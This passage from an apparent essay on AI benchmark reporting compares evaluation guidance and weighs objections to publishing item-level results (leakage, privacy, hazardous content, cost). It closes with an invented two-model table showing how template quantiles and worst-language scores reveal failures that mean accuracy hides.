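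| Burnell and colleagues | No specific request | Break results down by features likely to affect performance |
| Bean and colleagues | Include items that test sensitivity to changed inputs | Measure the parts of an ability separately |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Recognise prompt format as a source of variation | Too little on discrimination, according to NFHA |
| NAAIMES | Record the prompts tried and their effects | Measure the parts of an ability separately, with no request for results by language or demographic group |
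| OpenEval | Store the exact input with each response | Store item information where it exists |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Show the prompt settings where it has them | Attach scores to parts of a benchmark |

None of this guidance calls for a quantile of scores across prompt templates, or for worst-group accuracy along with the size of that group, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still publish a report that doesn't show that a model fails in a particular language.

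### Objections to publishing more

#### Leaked test items

If test items enter a model's training data, the model can memorise the answers and its score becomes meaningless. Some researchers have therefore proposed encrypting test data or restricting access to it. In an earlier version of the OpenEval paper, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply that secrecy would widen the gap between companies with private data and everyone else, and that published items and results help outsiders detect memorisation. The later version, however, accepts hidden test sets, access for verified researchers, and release after a fixed delay.

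Waiting a year to publish protects the items, but by then many buyers will have chosen a model and its developer may have replaced it. A better first step is to publish the response table immediately, without the text of the items. Each row would contain an item number, a subgroup, a template number, a run number and a score. Readers could then calculate every statistic in this section's paired comparison, as well as quantiles and subgroup accuracies. They could not check for ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys until the full release. For multiple-choice tests, the evaluator should also leave out the option the model chose, because a chosen letter next to a score of 1 reveals the answer.

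This approach would also suit tests on secret data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme, planned to start in summer 2026, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

#### Privacy and hazardous content

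Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy sometimes rules out releasing results for each item. Removing names may not protect privacy when subgroups are small. In the hospital data that Herlihy and colleagues used, only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. If a report gave both the model's predictions for this group and an error rate of 0%, a reader could work out the patients' outcomes. An evaluator can merge small groups in the public version and let approved researchers see the full results.

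Some benchmarks contain dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons, and a correct reply may be more dangerous than the question. Here too, publishing scores without the text is much less risky. Readers could still see whether a model's dangerous knowledge is spread evenly or concentrated in a few topics, though the topic labels might need to be vague.

#### Cost and reluctance

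Publishing existing scores requires no new model runs. The evaluator has to convert, check and upload them, and one run of one model on MMLU-Pro produces a table of only about 12,000 rows. Labelling items by hand takes more work, and maintaining a shared archive takes sustained effort from many groups. Testing more templates costs the most, so evaluators with little money can start with item-level results and subgroup scores and add templates later.

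Fear of criticism may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Burnell and colleagues note that many researchers worry others will find flaws in their systems or publish the next result first. They suggest giving each set of results a citable identifier and making release a condition of funding. Companies do not depend on research grants, so these incentives would affect them less. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith.

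#### Too much information for readers

A table with hundreds of scores is little use to an official with ten minutes to read it, and someone choosing between models may want a single ranking. *Evaluation Cards* therefore shows the same record in two views. The research view lists each missing setting by name, while the summary view has a plain-language note that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model. Early interviewees liked the tool, but its makers have not yet tested systematically whether it helps people make better decisions.

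### A compact results table

A report can give most readers what they need in a few rows and put the full response table in a separate file. In the following invented example, an evaluator tests two models on 2,000 questions, 250 written separately in each of eight languages. Each model answers every question once with each of 40 templates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy (95% interval) | 81.0% (79.4–82.6) | 82.0% (80.4–83.6) |
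| Median over templates | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| 5% quantile over templates | 78.5% | 62.0% |
| Worst language (95% interval) | Korean, 77% (71–82) | Swahili, 58% (52–64) |
| Items in that language | 250 | 250 |
| Number of templates | 40, fixed before testing | 40, fixed before testing |
| Replies the grader could not read | 0.2% | 1.7% |

The intervals for the mean account for the choice of questions but not the choice of templates. With 40 templates, the 5% quantile is the second-lowest score. The evaluator needs 80,000 answers per model to fill in the table this way. PromptEval could estimate the median and the 5% quantile from far fewer answers, but the report should then label them as estimates.

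Model B's mean is only one point higher than Model A's, and the intervals overlap. Its median is 2.5 points higher, so it would usually do better with a template picked at random. But its 5% quantile is 16.5 points lower, which is a serious drawback if users write their own prompts.

Model A's 77% in Korean is not a concern, because even if the model were equally good in all eight languages, its lowest score would typically be about 77.5% by chance. Chance cannot explain Model B's 58% in Swahili, so a buyer with Swahili-speaking users should choose Model A or ask whether the Swahili questions have a fault that particularly affects Model B.

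Unreadable replies, shown in the last row, may explain Model B's low quantile. Suppose three templates scored about 62% and the other 37 averaged 83.6%. Those three would then have about 1,300 fewer correct answers than if they had matched the average of the others. The 1,360 unreadable replies (1.7% of 80,000) could account for this whole shortfall if nearly all of them came from those three templates and contained correct answers. The response table would show which templates they came from, and the saved replies would show whether the answers were right.
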